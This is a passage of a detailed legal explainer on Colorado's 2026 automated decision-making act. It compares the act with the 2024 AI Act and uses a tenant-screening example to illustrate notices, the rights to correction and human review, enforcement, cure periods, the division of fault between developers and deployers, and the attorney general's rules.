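|---|---|---|
| January 4 | He applies online, where a link beside the form gives notice of the software | Software will play a part in the decision |
| January 11 | The software gives him 41, and the landlord opens ten other files | Nothing yet |
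| January 15 | She leases the apartment to someone else and sends him a two-line rejection | He did not get the apartment |
| February 10 | She sends the required account, 30 days after setting his file aside | She read only the ten files with the highest scores, and he has rights to correction and review |
| February 12 | He requests details about the tool and a copy of his data | The tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used |
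| March 1 | She sends the data | His file contains an eviction |
| March 3 | He sends a court record with the other man's birth date and asks for correction and review | |
| April 16 | She removes the eviction and reports the result of her review | Whether the rejection stands |

The Act sets only the February 10 deadline. The requests for data and correction probably follow the privacy law's timetable, which generally allows 45 days, and the August draft would also allow 45 days for human review. A deployer could act much faster, or it could take the full time at each stage and make the process longer than it is here.

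He may never learn how many points the eviction took off his score, because the screening company can treat the formula as a trade secret. He also has no right under the Act to see the other applicants' files or scores, so he cannot check whether he would have reached the final ten without the mistake.

By the time the applicant receives the landlord's explanation in February, she has already leased the apartment to someone else. The Act does not require her to keep it vacant while he seeks a review. The August draft would suspend an adverse outcome "where possible," but that would help a tenant disputing a lease renewal, who still lives in the apartment, more than an applicant who has already lost the apartment to someone else.

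The landlord might conclude that the applicant belonged among the ten finalists and still prefer the tenant she chose. She might find that his income is too low, or she might offer him her next vacancy. Any of these results could comply with the Act if she considered the evidence and did not default to the score. If she refused to review the decision, he could complain to the attorney general but could not sue her under the Act.

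The name of the screening company may be the most useful thing he learns. Removing the eviction from the landlord's records does not remove it from the company's database, where the next landlord could find it. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act usually lets tenants dispute such records directly with the company, so he can try to have the mistake corrected there before he applies for another apartment.

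## What did Colorado drop, keep and add?

The 2026 Act drops every duty that would have required a business to look for discrimination in its software. It keeps the duties to tell people about a tool and let them contest a decision, but weakens or alters them. It adds rules for dividing fault between developers and deployers when a decision is discriminatory.

Both laws use the same section numbers, so a citation to the 2024 Act may now lead to a different provision. Section 6-1-1704 of the 2024 Act covered telling people that they were talking to an AI, while the new section 6-1-1704 covers the notices that deployers must give. The table compares the 2024 text published by the Colorado General Assembly with the law it passed in 2026.

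| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No duty |
| Risk-management program | Deployers | No duty |
| Impact assessment | Deployers, yearly and within 90 days of certain changes | No duty |
| Check that a system is not discriminating | Deployers, yearly | No duty |
| Report to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | No duty |
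| Public statement about systems in use or on sale | Developers and deployers | No duty |
| Telling people they are talking to an AI | Any AI system meant to interact with consumers, unless obvious | No duty |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Uses, data, limitations, bias evaluation and safeguards | Uses, data categories, known limitations and instructions |
| Notice before a decision | Direct, with a description of the system | Brief, and a public posting is enough |
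| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's part, data types and sources; no deadline | The decision and the tool's role within 30 days; more on request |
| Correction | Any incorrect personal data | Incorrect or materially inaccurate data, but not scores or opinions |
| Human review | "If technically feasible" | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
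| Fixing a violation | A defense for businesses that found and fixed it themselves | 60 days after a notice, until 2030 |
| Discrimination suits under other state laws | No special rules | Fault divided between developer and deployer; some indemnity clauses void |
| Small deployers | Exempt from some duties | No general exemption |
| Legal services | Covered | Not covered |

### Reasonable care

The 2024 Act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Deployers had a wider duty than developers, who were responsible only for the intended and contracted uses of their systems, so a landlord who used tenant scores to hire a building manager would have been responsible for the foreseeable results.

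The Act did not define reasonable care, but in a suit by the attorney general, the court would have presumed that a business had used it if the business had met the Act's specific requirements and any rules he had adopted. He could have rebutted the presumption, for instance by showing that a company had kept using a formula after its own assessment found the formula biased. A business without the required paperwork could still have argued that it had been careful, but it would also have had to answer for the missing paperwork.

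The presumption applied only to the attorney general's cases, so it would not have helped a landlord sued by a rejected applicant under ordinary anti-discrimination law.

### Risk-management programs and impact assessments

A property company with 300 employees that used the tenant-screening score in all its buildings would have needed a risk-management program setting out the principles, procedures and staff it used to find and reduce risks of algorithmic discrimination. It would have had to keep the program up to date for as long as it used the score. The program had to be reasonable given the company's size, the system, the sensitivity and volume of the data, and an outside standard such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. One program could cover several systems.

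The impact assessment covered the particular tool. The company would have described the score's purpose and benefits, the data it used, any metrics for judging its performance, what applicants were told and how staff monitored it. The central part would have analyzed whether the score posed a foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination and described what the company had done to reduce it. The company would have had to include only what it reasonably knew or could obtain, and the developer would have had to supply the necessary information as far as feasible.

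*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), calls the dropped provisions "safety and testing requirements." "Testing" is generous, because the 2024 Act prescribed no particular test and no maximum error rate. It did require developers to document how they had evaluated a system for performance and for reducing discrimination, which assumes they did some evaluation.

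A deployer would have completed its first assessment when the law took effect or when it started using a system. It would have needed a new one within 90 days of any deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Giving less weight to income from disability benefits could have qualified, but a new layout for the landlord's screen would not. After such a change, the deployer would also have had to disclose how closely its use of the system had matched the developer's intended uses.

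A company could use a single assessment to cover a set of comparable systems, and could reuse one it had written for another law if that assessment was reasonably similar. The company had to keep its assessments for at least three years after it last used the system.

A deployer also had to review each system at least once a year to make sure it was not causing algorithmic discrimination. Summaries often leave out this duty, although it may have been the most demanding. A deployer could describe risks in general terms in an impact assessment, but would have found it hard to carry out the yearly review without comparing the system's results for different groups of applicants.

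The attorney general could have demanded the program, the assessments and the related records, and a company would have had up to 90 days to produce them. Colorado's open records law did not apply to these documents, so the public would not have seen them.

### Reports, public statements and chatbots

A deployer that discovered its system had caused algorithmic discrimination would have had to notify the attorney general without unreasonable delay and within 90 days. The reporting provision did not require the deployer to tell the people affected or the developer.

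A developer's duty began sooner, when its own testing showed that a system in use had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so, or when a deployer sent it a credible report of discrimination. It then had 90 days to disclose the risks to the attorney general and to every deployer and other developer it knew was involved with the system. A problem in one Denver building could therefore have led to a warning for every landlord using the same score. A rejected applicant's complaint alone would not have started the 90 days, because the report had to come from a deployer.

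The reporting duties depended on a company discovering discrimination. A company that never looked for it would have had nothing to report, but would have broken the rule on yearly reviews unless it qualified as a small deployer.

Developers and deployers also had to publish statements. A developer had to list the types of high-risk system it offered and summarize how it managed the risks of discrimination. It had to keep this statement accurate and update it within 90 days of substantially modifying a system. A deployer had to cover the same points for the systems it used and explain "in detail" the nature, source and extent of the information it collected, but it had to update its statement only periodically. A tenants' group could have used these statements to find out which companies scored rental applicants, without anyone having to apply for an apartment.

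The Colorado Privacy Act will still require some public disclosure about bias. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, companies covered by that law that profile people for decisions about housing, lending and similar services must explain the logic of the profiling in a privacy notice. They must also disclose whether they have evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias.

The 2024 Act would have required businesses to tell people when they were talking to an AI, unless this would have been obvious to a reasonable person. It had no exception for small businesses, so even a corner shop with a customer service chatbot would have had to comply. The 2026 Act drops this duty.

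### Notices and rights

David Stauss, a lawyer at Troutman Pepper Locke, said the new law gives people "limited rights in narrow circumstances," according to IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*. The rights to an explanation, correction and human review all come from the 2024 Act, with changes mostly in the details.

The 2024 Act already gave all three rights only to people who had received an adverse decision, although Rice's *SB 189* (2026) and FPF's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* both say that the new law narrows the rights by adding this limit.

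The requirements for the notice before a decision have shrunk more clearly. Under the 2024 Act, the landlord would have had to describe the software in plain language, state its purpose and the nature of the decision, and include her contact details. She would have had to send the notice directly to each applicant if she could, and tell applicants about any right under the Privacy Act to opt out of profiling. Under the new law, her notice does not have to describe the software or mention the opt-out.

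The 2024 Act would have entitled rejected applicants, without having to ask, to the principal reasons for the decision, including how and to what degree the software had contributed, and the types and sources of data it had used. The 2026 Act requires less in the first letter but sets a 30-day deadline, while the 2024 Act set no deadline for its explanation. Rice's chart lists a 45-day limit for answering requests under the 2024 Act, but the statute does not contain one.

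SB 26-189 weakens the right to human review in one respect and strengthens it in another. The 2024 Act required an appeal with human review "if technically feasible," and a landlord, for example, can almost always reread a file, whatever the cost. The only other exception was for appeals that were not in the person's best interest, such as when a delay might endanger someone's life. The new standard, "commercially reasonable," gives a business more room to refuse because of cost. But the 2024 Act did not define human review, so a reviewer might have satisfied it by glancing at the score and confirming it, which the new definition rules out.

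The 2026 Act also changed the rules on secrecy. Deployers no longer have to give a basis for withholding a trade secret, but developers must now disclose that they have withheld something.

### Cure periods, liability and exemptions

The 2024 Act gave businesses a defense if they could prove that they had discovered and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and that they otherwise followed a recognized risk-management framework. It did not give them a fixed time to correct violations. Under the 2026 Act, even a company that never looked for violations can wait for the attorney general's notice and then use the 60-day cure period, if he considers a cure possible.

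SB 26-189 adds rules for dividing fault between developers and deployers. It also adds a provision that voids contract terms making one company pay for the other's discriminatory acts.

Marmor and colleagues describe the accommodations for hospitals, insurers, lenders, schools and medical devices as "absent or underdeveloped" in the 2024 Act. This is most accurate for hospitals and schools. The Act exempted HIPAA covered entities only for certain AI-generated health-care recommendations that were not high-risk, so it did little to relieve them of the duties for high-risk systems. It had no special rule for schools subject to FERPA. Insurers, however, already had a broad exemption.

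The 2024 Act would have treated a bank as compliant if its regulators examined it under AI standards at least as strict as Colorado's, including regular audits for discrimination. The 2026 Act drops that exemption but lets lenders combine their state and federal notices. It also drops the 2024 exemptions for some federal contractors and for many systems that federal agencies had approved, though it keeps a narrower one for medical devices that the FDA oversees.

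Under the 2024 Act, a business that claimed an exemption in the section on other legal obligations had to prove that it qualified. The new law has no equivalent provision.

### Changes in scope

The signed text of the 2026 Act drops legal services from the covered domains, a change several summaries miss. Marmor and colleagues write that the domains "remain unchanged," FPF also treats them as the same, and Rice's chart includes legal services under both laws. If a nonprofit legal clinic uses software to choose which tenants facing eviction to represent, the tenants it turns away have no rights under the 2026 Act, although the 2024 Act would have covered that decision.

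Two other domains are also narrower. "Housing" now means the lease or purchase of residential real estate in Colorado, which probably leaves out a private shelter that uses a score to assign beds. "Employment" now requires an actual or possible employer-employee relationship, which excludes independent contractors. FPF's reading that the new law covers only hiring is doubtful, because the Act also covers compensation and its definition of "consumer" includes employees.

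Marmor and colleagues consider the range of covered technology broader than before, while FPF considers it narrower, and both have a point. The 2024 Act applied only to systems that infer how to generate an output, so simple software that applies a fixed income cutoff may be covered for the first time. But under the old law, an AI output only had to help with a decision and be capable of changing it, whereas the new law requires the output to affect the result. The new law also requires the software to process personal data, but this probably excludes little, since a tool that assesses a person nearly always uses data about that person.

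The 2024 Act also excluded calculators, spreadsheets, anti-fraud tools and other listed technologies, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. The corresponding exclusions in the 2026 Act do not have this exception.

Small deployers have lost an exemption, but this may make little difference to them. It covered the risk-management program, the assessments and yearly review, and the public statement, none of which the 2026 Act requires from anyone. To qualify, a business had to have fewer than 50 employees, use the system as the developer intended, avoid training it on its own data, and show consumers any suitable impact assessment that the developer had given it. A landlord with one apartment would have owed notices, explanations and appeals under either law, but she must now also keep compliance records.

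### From the system to the single decision

Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the overall change as a move from "a comprehensive governance framework to a disclosure-driven regime." The effect of this change depends on what has gone wrong. The man with another tenant's eviction in his file can recognize and prove the error once he sees the data. Both laws give him a way to correct the record and ask for another decision.

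A disabled applicant whose benefits lower her score has no error to correct, because the landlord's information about her income is accurate. Her letter covers only her own rejection and does not show that other disabled applicants also scored badly. Under the 2024 Act, the 300-employee property company would have had to look for that pattern every year and report any discrimination it found, even if no applicant had complained. Under the 2026 Act, she can ask for a human to reconsider her application. Even if the reviewer offers her an apartment, the company can keep using the same formula for other applicants.

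## Who enforces the law, and who pays when a decision discriminates?

A disabled applicant whose benefits lower her tenant score may have a discrimination claim under Colorado laws that predate the 2026 Act, and she can bring that claim herself. If the property company never sends her the explanation the 2026 Act requires, she can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue over it.

Discriminating and breaking the Act's notice rules are separate violations, and a company can commit either without the other. Following the Act is no defense to a discrimination suit.

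| | Violation of the 2026 Act | Discrimination under older state law |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A landlord sends no explanation after a rejection | A tenant score unlawfully disadvantages disabled applicants |
| Who can sue | Only the attorney general | The person affected, as existing law allows |
| What a company may have to pay | Civil penalties, to the state | Damages, to the person |
| Time to fix the problem first | Usually 60 days, until 2030 | None under the Act |
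| Developer and deployer | Each answers for its own duties | The court divides fault between them |

### The attorney general's role

The 2026 Act makes a violation a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, the state's general law against misleading business conduct. County district attorneys and injured consumers can normally sue under that law, as the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Chapter 29* explains. The signed text published by the Colorado General Assembly bars both from suing over violations of the 2026 Act. For example, a Denver district attorney who learns that a landlord isn't giving the required notices would have to leave the case to the attorney general.

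A private plaintiff must show that a deceptive practice caused actual damages, but the state does not have to, according to the Colorado Judicial Branch. The attorney general could therefore sue a landlord who sent rejected applicants no explanations, even if the landlord would have rejected them all anyway.

Consumers keep the rights they already had under the Consumer Protection Act. Suppose a landlord's website promises that an employee reads every application, but no one opens fifty of them. An applicant could argue that the promise itself was deceptive, though she would have to prove that it harmed her. The landlord would reply that her real complaint is about a missing notice, which only the attorney general can pursue.

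Phil Weiser, whose office is writing the rules, won the November election for governor (Paul, 2026, *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx*). Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, will succeed him as attorney general, according to the election-night projection in KOAA's *Democrat Jena Griswold projected to become Colorado's next Attorney General* (2026). She will choose which violations to pursue once the April order in the xAI case allows it.

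### Penalties

The maximum civil penalty is $20,000 per violation. Under the penalty statute reproduced by FindLaw, each consumer or transaction counts separately. A landlord who failed to send explanations to fifty people could owe up to $1 million, although a court could set a far smaller sum. The maximum rises to $50,000 for a violation against an elderly person, and breaking a court order issued under the law can cost another $10,000 each time. A 2019 change, described in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act*, raised the general maximum from $2,000 and the maximum for violations against elderly people from $10,000.

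Penalties go into the state's general fund, so the rejected applicants would receive none of that money. A court can order restitution in some cases, but an applicant might struggle to show what a missing letter cost her.

The statute also penalizes anyone who "causes another to violate" the law. A screening company that wrongly told its customers they did not need to post a notice could be penalized even if its own documents complied.

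### The 60-day cure period

If the attorney general thinks a violation can be corrected, he or she must send the company a notice of violation before suing. The company then has 60 days from receiving the notice to correct the violation.

The Act does not define what counts as curing a violation. A landlord who forgot to send explanations could send them late, but by then she may have leased the apartment and the applicants may have moved elsewhere. The attorney general could accept the late letters or decide that the violation can no longer be cured, so companies cannot count on being allowed to fix a mistake.

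The attorney general can also skip the cure period after showing that a company violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly. The Act doesn't define either word. If one oversight leaves fifty applicants without letters, that is fifty violations under the penalty statute, and the attorney general might call them repeated. The landlord would answer that she made one mistake. Her reading is more plausible, since otherwise any large employer or lender would lose the cure period the first time something went wrong. Crenshaw asked for a rule confirming that the two words refer to "systemic or uncorrected noncompliance rather than isolated errors."

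The official *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (Armstrong and Vivek, 2026) is misleading about what happens after a company cures a violation. It said that the attorney general could not seek penalties after a timely cure but could still seek an injunction. The signed law contains neither provision. It allows a suit if the company fails to cure, which implies that a timely cure normally prevents one. If a violation comes to light during a lawsuit, the court may treat a cure within 60 days of written notice as a reason to reduce the penalty.

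The cure provisions will be repealed on January 1, 2030, after which the attorney general can sue without giving a company time to correct anything. From January 2028 until the same repeal takes effect, the attorney general must report to legislators each year. The reports must give separate figures for developers and deployers on how many cases the office has filed and completed, how many cure periods it has offered, how many companies missed them, and how many violations it considered impossible to cure.

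The Act requires this report "every year thereafter," but that requirement is in the subsection that expires. Only the January 2028 and January 2029 reports will be due, so legislators may never receive figures on enforcement without a cure period. The first report could also consist mostly of zeros if the April order lasts through 2027.

### Money and staff

Lawmakers gave the attorney general's Department of Law $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for the fiscal year ending in June 2027. The post is for an assistant attorney general to consult interested groups and write the rules. *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (McLeer, 2026) recorded earlier figures of $100,403 and 0.8 of a post. These fell after the department lowered its estimate of the work.

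The Act provides no money for the following year and no new staff to investigate companies. Armstrong and Vivek expected the department's existing staff to handle complaints and rank them against its other complaints about deceptive business practices. They also assumed that companies would generally obey the law and that few cases would reach court.

The office will therefore probably bring few cases and prefer those that affect many people. A single large penalty could still influence other companies, but a landlord with one apartment is an unlikely target. Investigators can check for a missing public notice by visiting a website. They will usually need a complaint or the company's records to discover that it failed to send a letter, and an applicant who hears nothing may not know that software was involved.

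### Discrimination suits under existing law

The 2026 Act preserves people's rights under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act and other state and federal laws. A landlord cannot defend herself by blaming the software, because the Act provides that using automated decision-making technology does not excuse anyone from following those laws. The April order does not delay private suits, because it restrains only the attorney general.

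Section 6-1-1707 adds rules for lawsuits under state anti-discrimination law over a decision that a covered tool materially influenced. The court must divide fault among developers and deployers according to how much each contributed to the violation. These rules can also apply to hospitals, because the health-care exemption covers the Act's other main sections but not this one.

The Act is less clear about when someone can sue a developer at all, and the courts will have to settle that question. It provides that a developer "may be held liable" for discrimination but creates no new private right of action. A screening company could argue that it is liable only if earlier laws already made it so, and that those laws mainly concern the employers and landlords who make decisions. An applicant could reply that a rule for dividing fault with developers would be pointless if no one could hold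 them liable.

A developer is liable only if two further conditions are met. The tool must have materially influenced the unlawful decision, and the deployer must have used it in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If a screening company's contract forbids using tenant scores for hiring but the company advertises them for that purpose, the contract should not protect it.

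### An example with $100,000 in damages

Suppose a property company chooses tenants using a screening company's score that marks down disability benefits. A court finds that this was unlawful discrimination and that it cost one applicant $100,000. It assigns 70% of the fault to the screening company, which designed the formula, and 30% to the property company, which kept using the score after its own staff had questioned the results. The screening company owes the applicant $70,000 and the property company owes her $30,000.

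Suppose the property company instead uses the tenant score to hire a building manager and unlawfully rejects a disabled candidate, who also loses $100,000. The screening company never intended, advertised or agreed to this use, so it owes nothing, and the property company would ordinarily owe the full amount.

| Situation | Screening company pays | Property company pays | Applicant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
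| Score used to choose tenants | $70,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Same use, but the screening company is bankrupt and cannot pay | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Score used to hire a building manager | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The middle row assumes that Colorado's usual rule against joint liability applies. Under Senator Rodriguez's original 2025 bill, the applicant could have collected the full $100,000 from the property company. The company would then have had to try to recover anything beyond its own share from its bankrupt supplier.

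In the hiring case, the property company might still argue that the screening company was partly at fault for failing to warn customers against such uses. If a court reduced the property company's share for that reason, the candidate would lose the difference, because the screening company is not liable for unintended uses. The better reading leaves the property company responsible for the whole loss, because the Act expressly preserves a deployer's liability for using a tool in an unintended way. That passage includes the condition "if the developer of the covered ADMT complied" with its documentation duties, so a property company that never received instructions would have a somewhat stronger argument.

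### What the Act leaves to existing law

Section 6-1-1707 creates no joint and several liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law." An applicant can therefore still rely on any joint and several liability that Colorado law already allows, even though the section's heading includes the words "no joint and several liability."

Colorado's general statute on shared fault, reproduced in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5*, makes each defendant pay only its own share of the damages unless defendants "consciously conspire and deliberately pursue a common plan" to commit a wrong. That exception could cover a landlord and a developer who agreed to design a score that kept out disabled tenants, but it would not cover a landlord who merely bought a badly designed score.

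Courts have applied the statute broadly. In *Slack v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court held that it divides liability between intentional and negligent wrongdoers, so a landlord who discriminated deliberately would not automatically have to pay for a developer's carelessness. The Colorado Court of Appeals ruled in *Blakeland v. Taghavi* (2023), a case about environmental damage to property, that the statute prevents joint and several liability even when no one can separate the harm each defendant caused. When someone loses an apartment, the harm usually can't be separated by defendant either.

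An applicant could argue that the shared-fault statute does not cover discrimination, because it applies only to suits over death or "an injury to person or property." If the court agreed, the 2026 Act would still require it to divide fault. But courts also divide fault under joint liability, to work out what the defendants owe each other, so the division alone would not determine who bears the loss when a developer is bankrupt.

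She could also argue that the property company is liable for the actions of the screening company it hired. The legal reference chapter *Non-Party Liability* explains that the shared-fault statute does not split liability between an employer and an employee whose negligence the law attributes to the employer. This argument works for a leasing agent on the property company's payroll, but it is weaker for an outside software company because the 2026 Act specifically requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers.

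Where the shared-fault statute applies, suing only one company is risky for the applicant. The property company can name the screening company as partly at fault, normally within 90 days after the suit begins, even if she has not sued the screening company. If the court then assigned 70% of the fault to the screening company, she would win only $30,000. The 2026 Act preserves the ordinary rules for adding parties to a lawsuit, and she can learn the developer's name by requesting details about the tool.

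The Act's division of fault does not apply to claims under federal anti-discrimination law. If the applicant also sues under the federal Fair Housing Act, federal law determines how the two companies share liability on that claim.

### Contract clauses that shift the cost

A developer with strong bargaining power could otherwise use its contracts to avoid paying its share. In the tenant example, the license might require the property company to reimburse the screening company for any discrimination claim. The property company would then pay the screening company's $70,000 as well as its own $30,000.

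The Act voids such an indemnity clause when it protects a company from damages for its own acts or omissions that violate Colorado anti-discrimination law. It also voids promises to "defend" the other company against that liability. The ban applies whichever company the clause protects, so a large bank cannot make a small software startup pay for the bank's own discrimination.

Colorado already had a similar rule for construction contracts. The legislature adopted it after finding that construction businesses were using contracts to pass on financial responsibility for their own negligence.

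The 2026 Act makes an exception for unintended uses. If the screening company has given its customers the required documents, it can enforce a clause that makes the property company cover the screening company's legal costs when someone sues over the hiring of the building manager. The Act's ban on such clauses also mentions only Colorado anti-discrimination law, so a clause covering federal claims may still be enforceable.

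Marmor and colleagues urge companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately. The Act has no exception for contracts signed before 2027, so an old indemnity clause may fail in a dispute over a decision made after the law takes effect. Companies can still insure themselves against discrimination claims, and a developer can charge more for its software to cover the risk.

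## What do the attorney general's rules add?

The 2026 Act gives a rejected applicant a right to an explanation, but it leaves open whether the explanation must include reasons, whether a company must name its data sources, and when it can refuse a human review. The attorney general's rules address all three questions. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser adopted the rules on November 19. They take effect with the Act on January 1, 2027.

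The rules also affect which decisions the Act covers. If a company looks at a person's score before deciding, the adopted text presumes that the score materially influenced the decision unless the company has evidence to the contrary.

### Required and optional rules

Before January 1, Weiser had to write rules on the explanation that follows an adverse outcome and on the rights to correct data and ask for a human review. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* describes his power to write rules on the rest of the Act as discretionary. The Act specifically allows him to write "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators" for the term "materially influence."

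Besides the required subjects, the department used its discretion to propose rules on material influence, developers' documents, and companies that build their products from other companies' tools.

The attorney general's office also combined these rules with rules for HB 26-1263, a separate chatbot law that does not require rules. Among other things, that law makes operators of conversational AI services tell users they are dealing with an AI. This restores part of a duty that the 2026 Act dropped, although the law exempts some chatbots limited to a narrow topic, such as billing questions.

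### From the August draft to adoption

The department took informal comments until July 13 and filed a draft (4 CCR 904-6) on August 11. According to the Colorado Attorney General's rulemaking page, the department planned to circulate a revised draft by September 23. The interim draft that groups discussed in their October comments is dated October 6, 20 days before the hearing and the comment deadline, both on October 26.

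At the hearing, technology, banking and other business groups warned that the rules could conflict with existing laws, Law360 reported. A lawyer for the advocacy group EPIC testified that the rules were too weak. Weiser adopted the final text just over three weeks later.

The presumption of material influence moved from Rule 6.1 in the October draft to Rule 6.2 in the final text, so at least the numbering changed. Companies should check any draft provision against the adopted version before relying on it.

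### Two standards for material influence

Under the Act, software materially influences a decision only if its output is more than a trivial, or "de minimis," factor and affects the outcome. In August the Colorado Department of Law proposed two definitions of a trivial factor and asked the public which to adopt.

Under Standard 1, a factor is trivial only if its effect on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental." It does not become trivial just because something else mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is trivial if it is not a "substantial factor," and may be trivial if independent evidence played a significantly larger role.

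Suppose a property manager in Aurora receives eight applications for one apartment. For each applicant, a screening company sends her a score and the credit and court records behind it. She reads all eight reports and calls the applicants' former landlords. She then rejects a man who scored 41, mainly because of an eviction on his report, which actually belongs to another man with the same name.

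| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When an output is trivial | Its effect is only trifling, trivial or incidental | It is not a substantial factor |
| If other evidence mattered more | The output can still count | The output may not count |
| Evidence that helps the company | A judgment recorded before seeing the output; never viewing it; deciding against it; a documented cutoff; other proof of independent judgment | An independent review of substantial information that supports the outcome, by someone with the authority and knowledge to decide |
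| The Aurora rejection | Probably covered | Probably not covered |

The manager saw the score before she decided and had not recorded her own judgment first, which is relevant under Standard 1. The court record may have mattered more, but that alone would not make the score trivial. She would probably owe the man an explanation.

Under Standard 2, the landlord could cite the court record and her phone calls. If they played a significantly larger role than the score, she would owe the applicant no explanation, correction or review under the Act, even though the court record was wrong. He could reply that the eviction entry was itself an output, because the software had matched the record to him. Federal credit reporting law would probably still require her to tell him that she had used a screening report.

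According to Byte Back, it was easier under Standard 2 to argue that a tool falls outside the Act. The department adopted that standard in its October draft, and Crenshaw welcomed the choice on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The department also kept one idea from Standard 1, allowing a company to rebut the presumption by showing that it applied a hard cutoff consistently. For example, a landlord who rejects everyone with an income below a fixed amount could use this evidence if a rejected applicant also had a low score.

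Standard 1 is closer to the wording of the Act, because a factor can be more than trivial without being substantial. The October draft sets a higher threshold for a "substantial factor" than the 2024 Act did, where the term meant a factor that assisted a decision and could alter the outcome.

A rejected applicant can do little to challenge that choice, because only the attorney general can enforce the Act. The choice could also affect private discrimination suits. Under the Act's rules on fault, a developer is liable only if its tool materially influenced the decision, so a screening company could cite Standard 2 to argue that it isn't liable because the property manager did its own review.

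### The presumption

In the August draft, both standards used the same presumption. It applied when three conditions were met:

- The software ranked, scored, classified or otherwise assessed the person, set a threshold or narrowed the options.
- The decision-maker reviewed the output before or while deciding, or the output determined what information the decision-maker saw.
- The decision was consistent with the output.

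All three conditions apply to the Denver landlord who opens only the ten files with the highest scores. She never read the files of the fifty people she rejected, so she cannot show that other information outweighed their scores. All fifty people would be covered under either standard.

Crenshaw objected mainly to the third condition, which the October draft kept. He argued that it confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may agree with the software for her own reasons. In his view, the presumption it triggers "penalizes accuracy" and removes some of the incentive to have a person review decisions. He wanted the department to drop the condition and use the factors for rebutting the presumption as the test.

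He is right that agreement does not prove influence. But the presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the company knows how it made the decision, while the applicant usually does not. A reviewer who had independent grounds can rebut the presumption by showing them. Removing only the third condition would also broaden the presumption, because it would apply to a reviewer who saw a low score and approved the applicant anyway.

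The adopted rule may have moved in that direction. As quoted by Staney, it applies to an output "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process," and his summary does not mention agreement with the outcome. "Deployer" is also broader than "decision-maker," so a company has still reviewed the scores if a leasing assistant sees them but her manager does not.

According to Staney, a company needs evidence of what else the decision-maker looked at, how much time they had, and whether they had authority to disagree in order to rebut the adopted presumption. Neither August standard listed time as a factor. A manager who spent twenty seconds on each file would struggle to claim an independent review, even if every court record was on her screen.

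CCIA wanted general-purpose tools to fall outside the Act whenever a person had authority over the decision, but under the adopted rule that authority is only part of the evidence. Companies will therefore have to record how people decide as well as what the software produces. Staney doubts that many hiring teams have ever written down how they decide.

Consumer groups had the opposite concern from the Chamber's. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, called the proposed rules a positive step but said deployers could still use some provisions to evade responsibility. The Aurora case supports their concern, because the manager could avoid every duty to the man she rejected by carefully reviewing inaccurate records. However, a company that merely approves the software's choices would have no evidence of a careful review.

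### Reasons and scores

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules would require companies to give specific principal reasons for an adverse outcome, such as "credit score and length of employment." Citing the company's "internal standards" would not be enough.

This rule restores a requirement of the 2024 Act that the legislature left out of SB 26-189. A company could argue that the department has exceeded its authority under the new statute. The department could answer that the statute orders it to clarify these explanations, and that it is hard to describe a tool's role in a decision without saying why the decision went against the person.

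The August draft contains several further requirements for the explanation:

- If a score was a principal reason, the company must disclose the score and the data behind it.
- If the software inferred something about the person, the company must identify the inference and the data it came from.
- If one fact caused an automatic denial, such as a credit score of 580, the company must disclose that fact.
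- If information was missing, the company must list what it would have needed.

The fifty people whose files the Denver landlord never opened would get a much more useful letter. She would have to tell the man with the mistaken eviction that he scored 41 and that the score reflected an eviction record, not just that she read the ten files with the highest scores. He could then dispute the record without first requesting his data.

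The draft rules could also limit the tools that companies buy, because a company would violate the Act if it could not explain how a tool influenced the decision or used the person's data. The trade-secret exception would let the landlord keep the formula private, but she would still have to understand the tool well enough to explain its part in the rejection.

Even a specific reason may not tell people what to challenge. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of a comment filed by graduate student Kerry Thornhill, gives the example of an applicant whose record shows four months of relevant experience when the employer wanted twelve. The applicant would not know whether to question the record or the requirement if told only that the employer considered "employment information." The August draft's example, "length of employment," is more specific but still leaves out both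 numbers.

The draft also has an exception that could leave many tenants with less information. A company that must send an adverse action notice under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Fair Credit Reporting Act could use that notice instead of writing a separate one. The company would have to add instructions for getting details about the tool and an explanation of the person's rights, but it would not have to add the tool's role or the principal reasons for the decision.

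The Act makes this allowance only for lenders, whose federal notices generally have to give reasons. The draft extends it to anyone who must send a notice under either federal law, including landlords who reject people because of a screening report. Those notices name the company that supplied the report but generally don't have to explain the landlord's decision. The man with the mistaken eviction could therefore lose his explanation even though a screening report caused the error. He could still request his data and find the eviction there.

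Under the August draft, a company that can reach the person in two ways, such as email and post, would have to send the explanation both ways. It would also have to write the explanation in the languages it ordinarily uses with customers. A landlord who advertises in English and Spanish would have to write it in both. One who uses only English could argue that English is enough, even though the Act requires notices to be reasonably accessible to people with limited English.

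### Naming the sources of data

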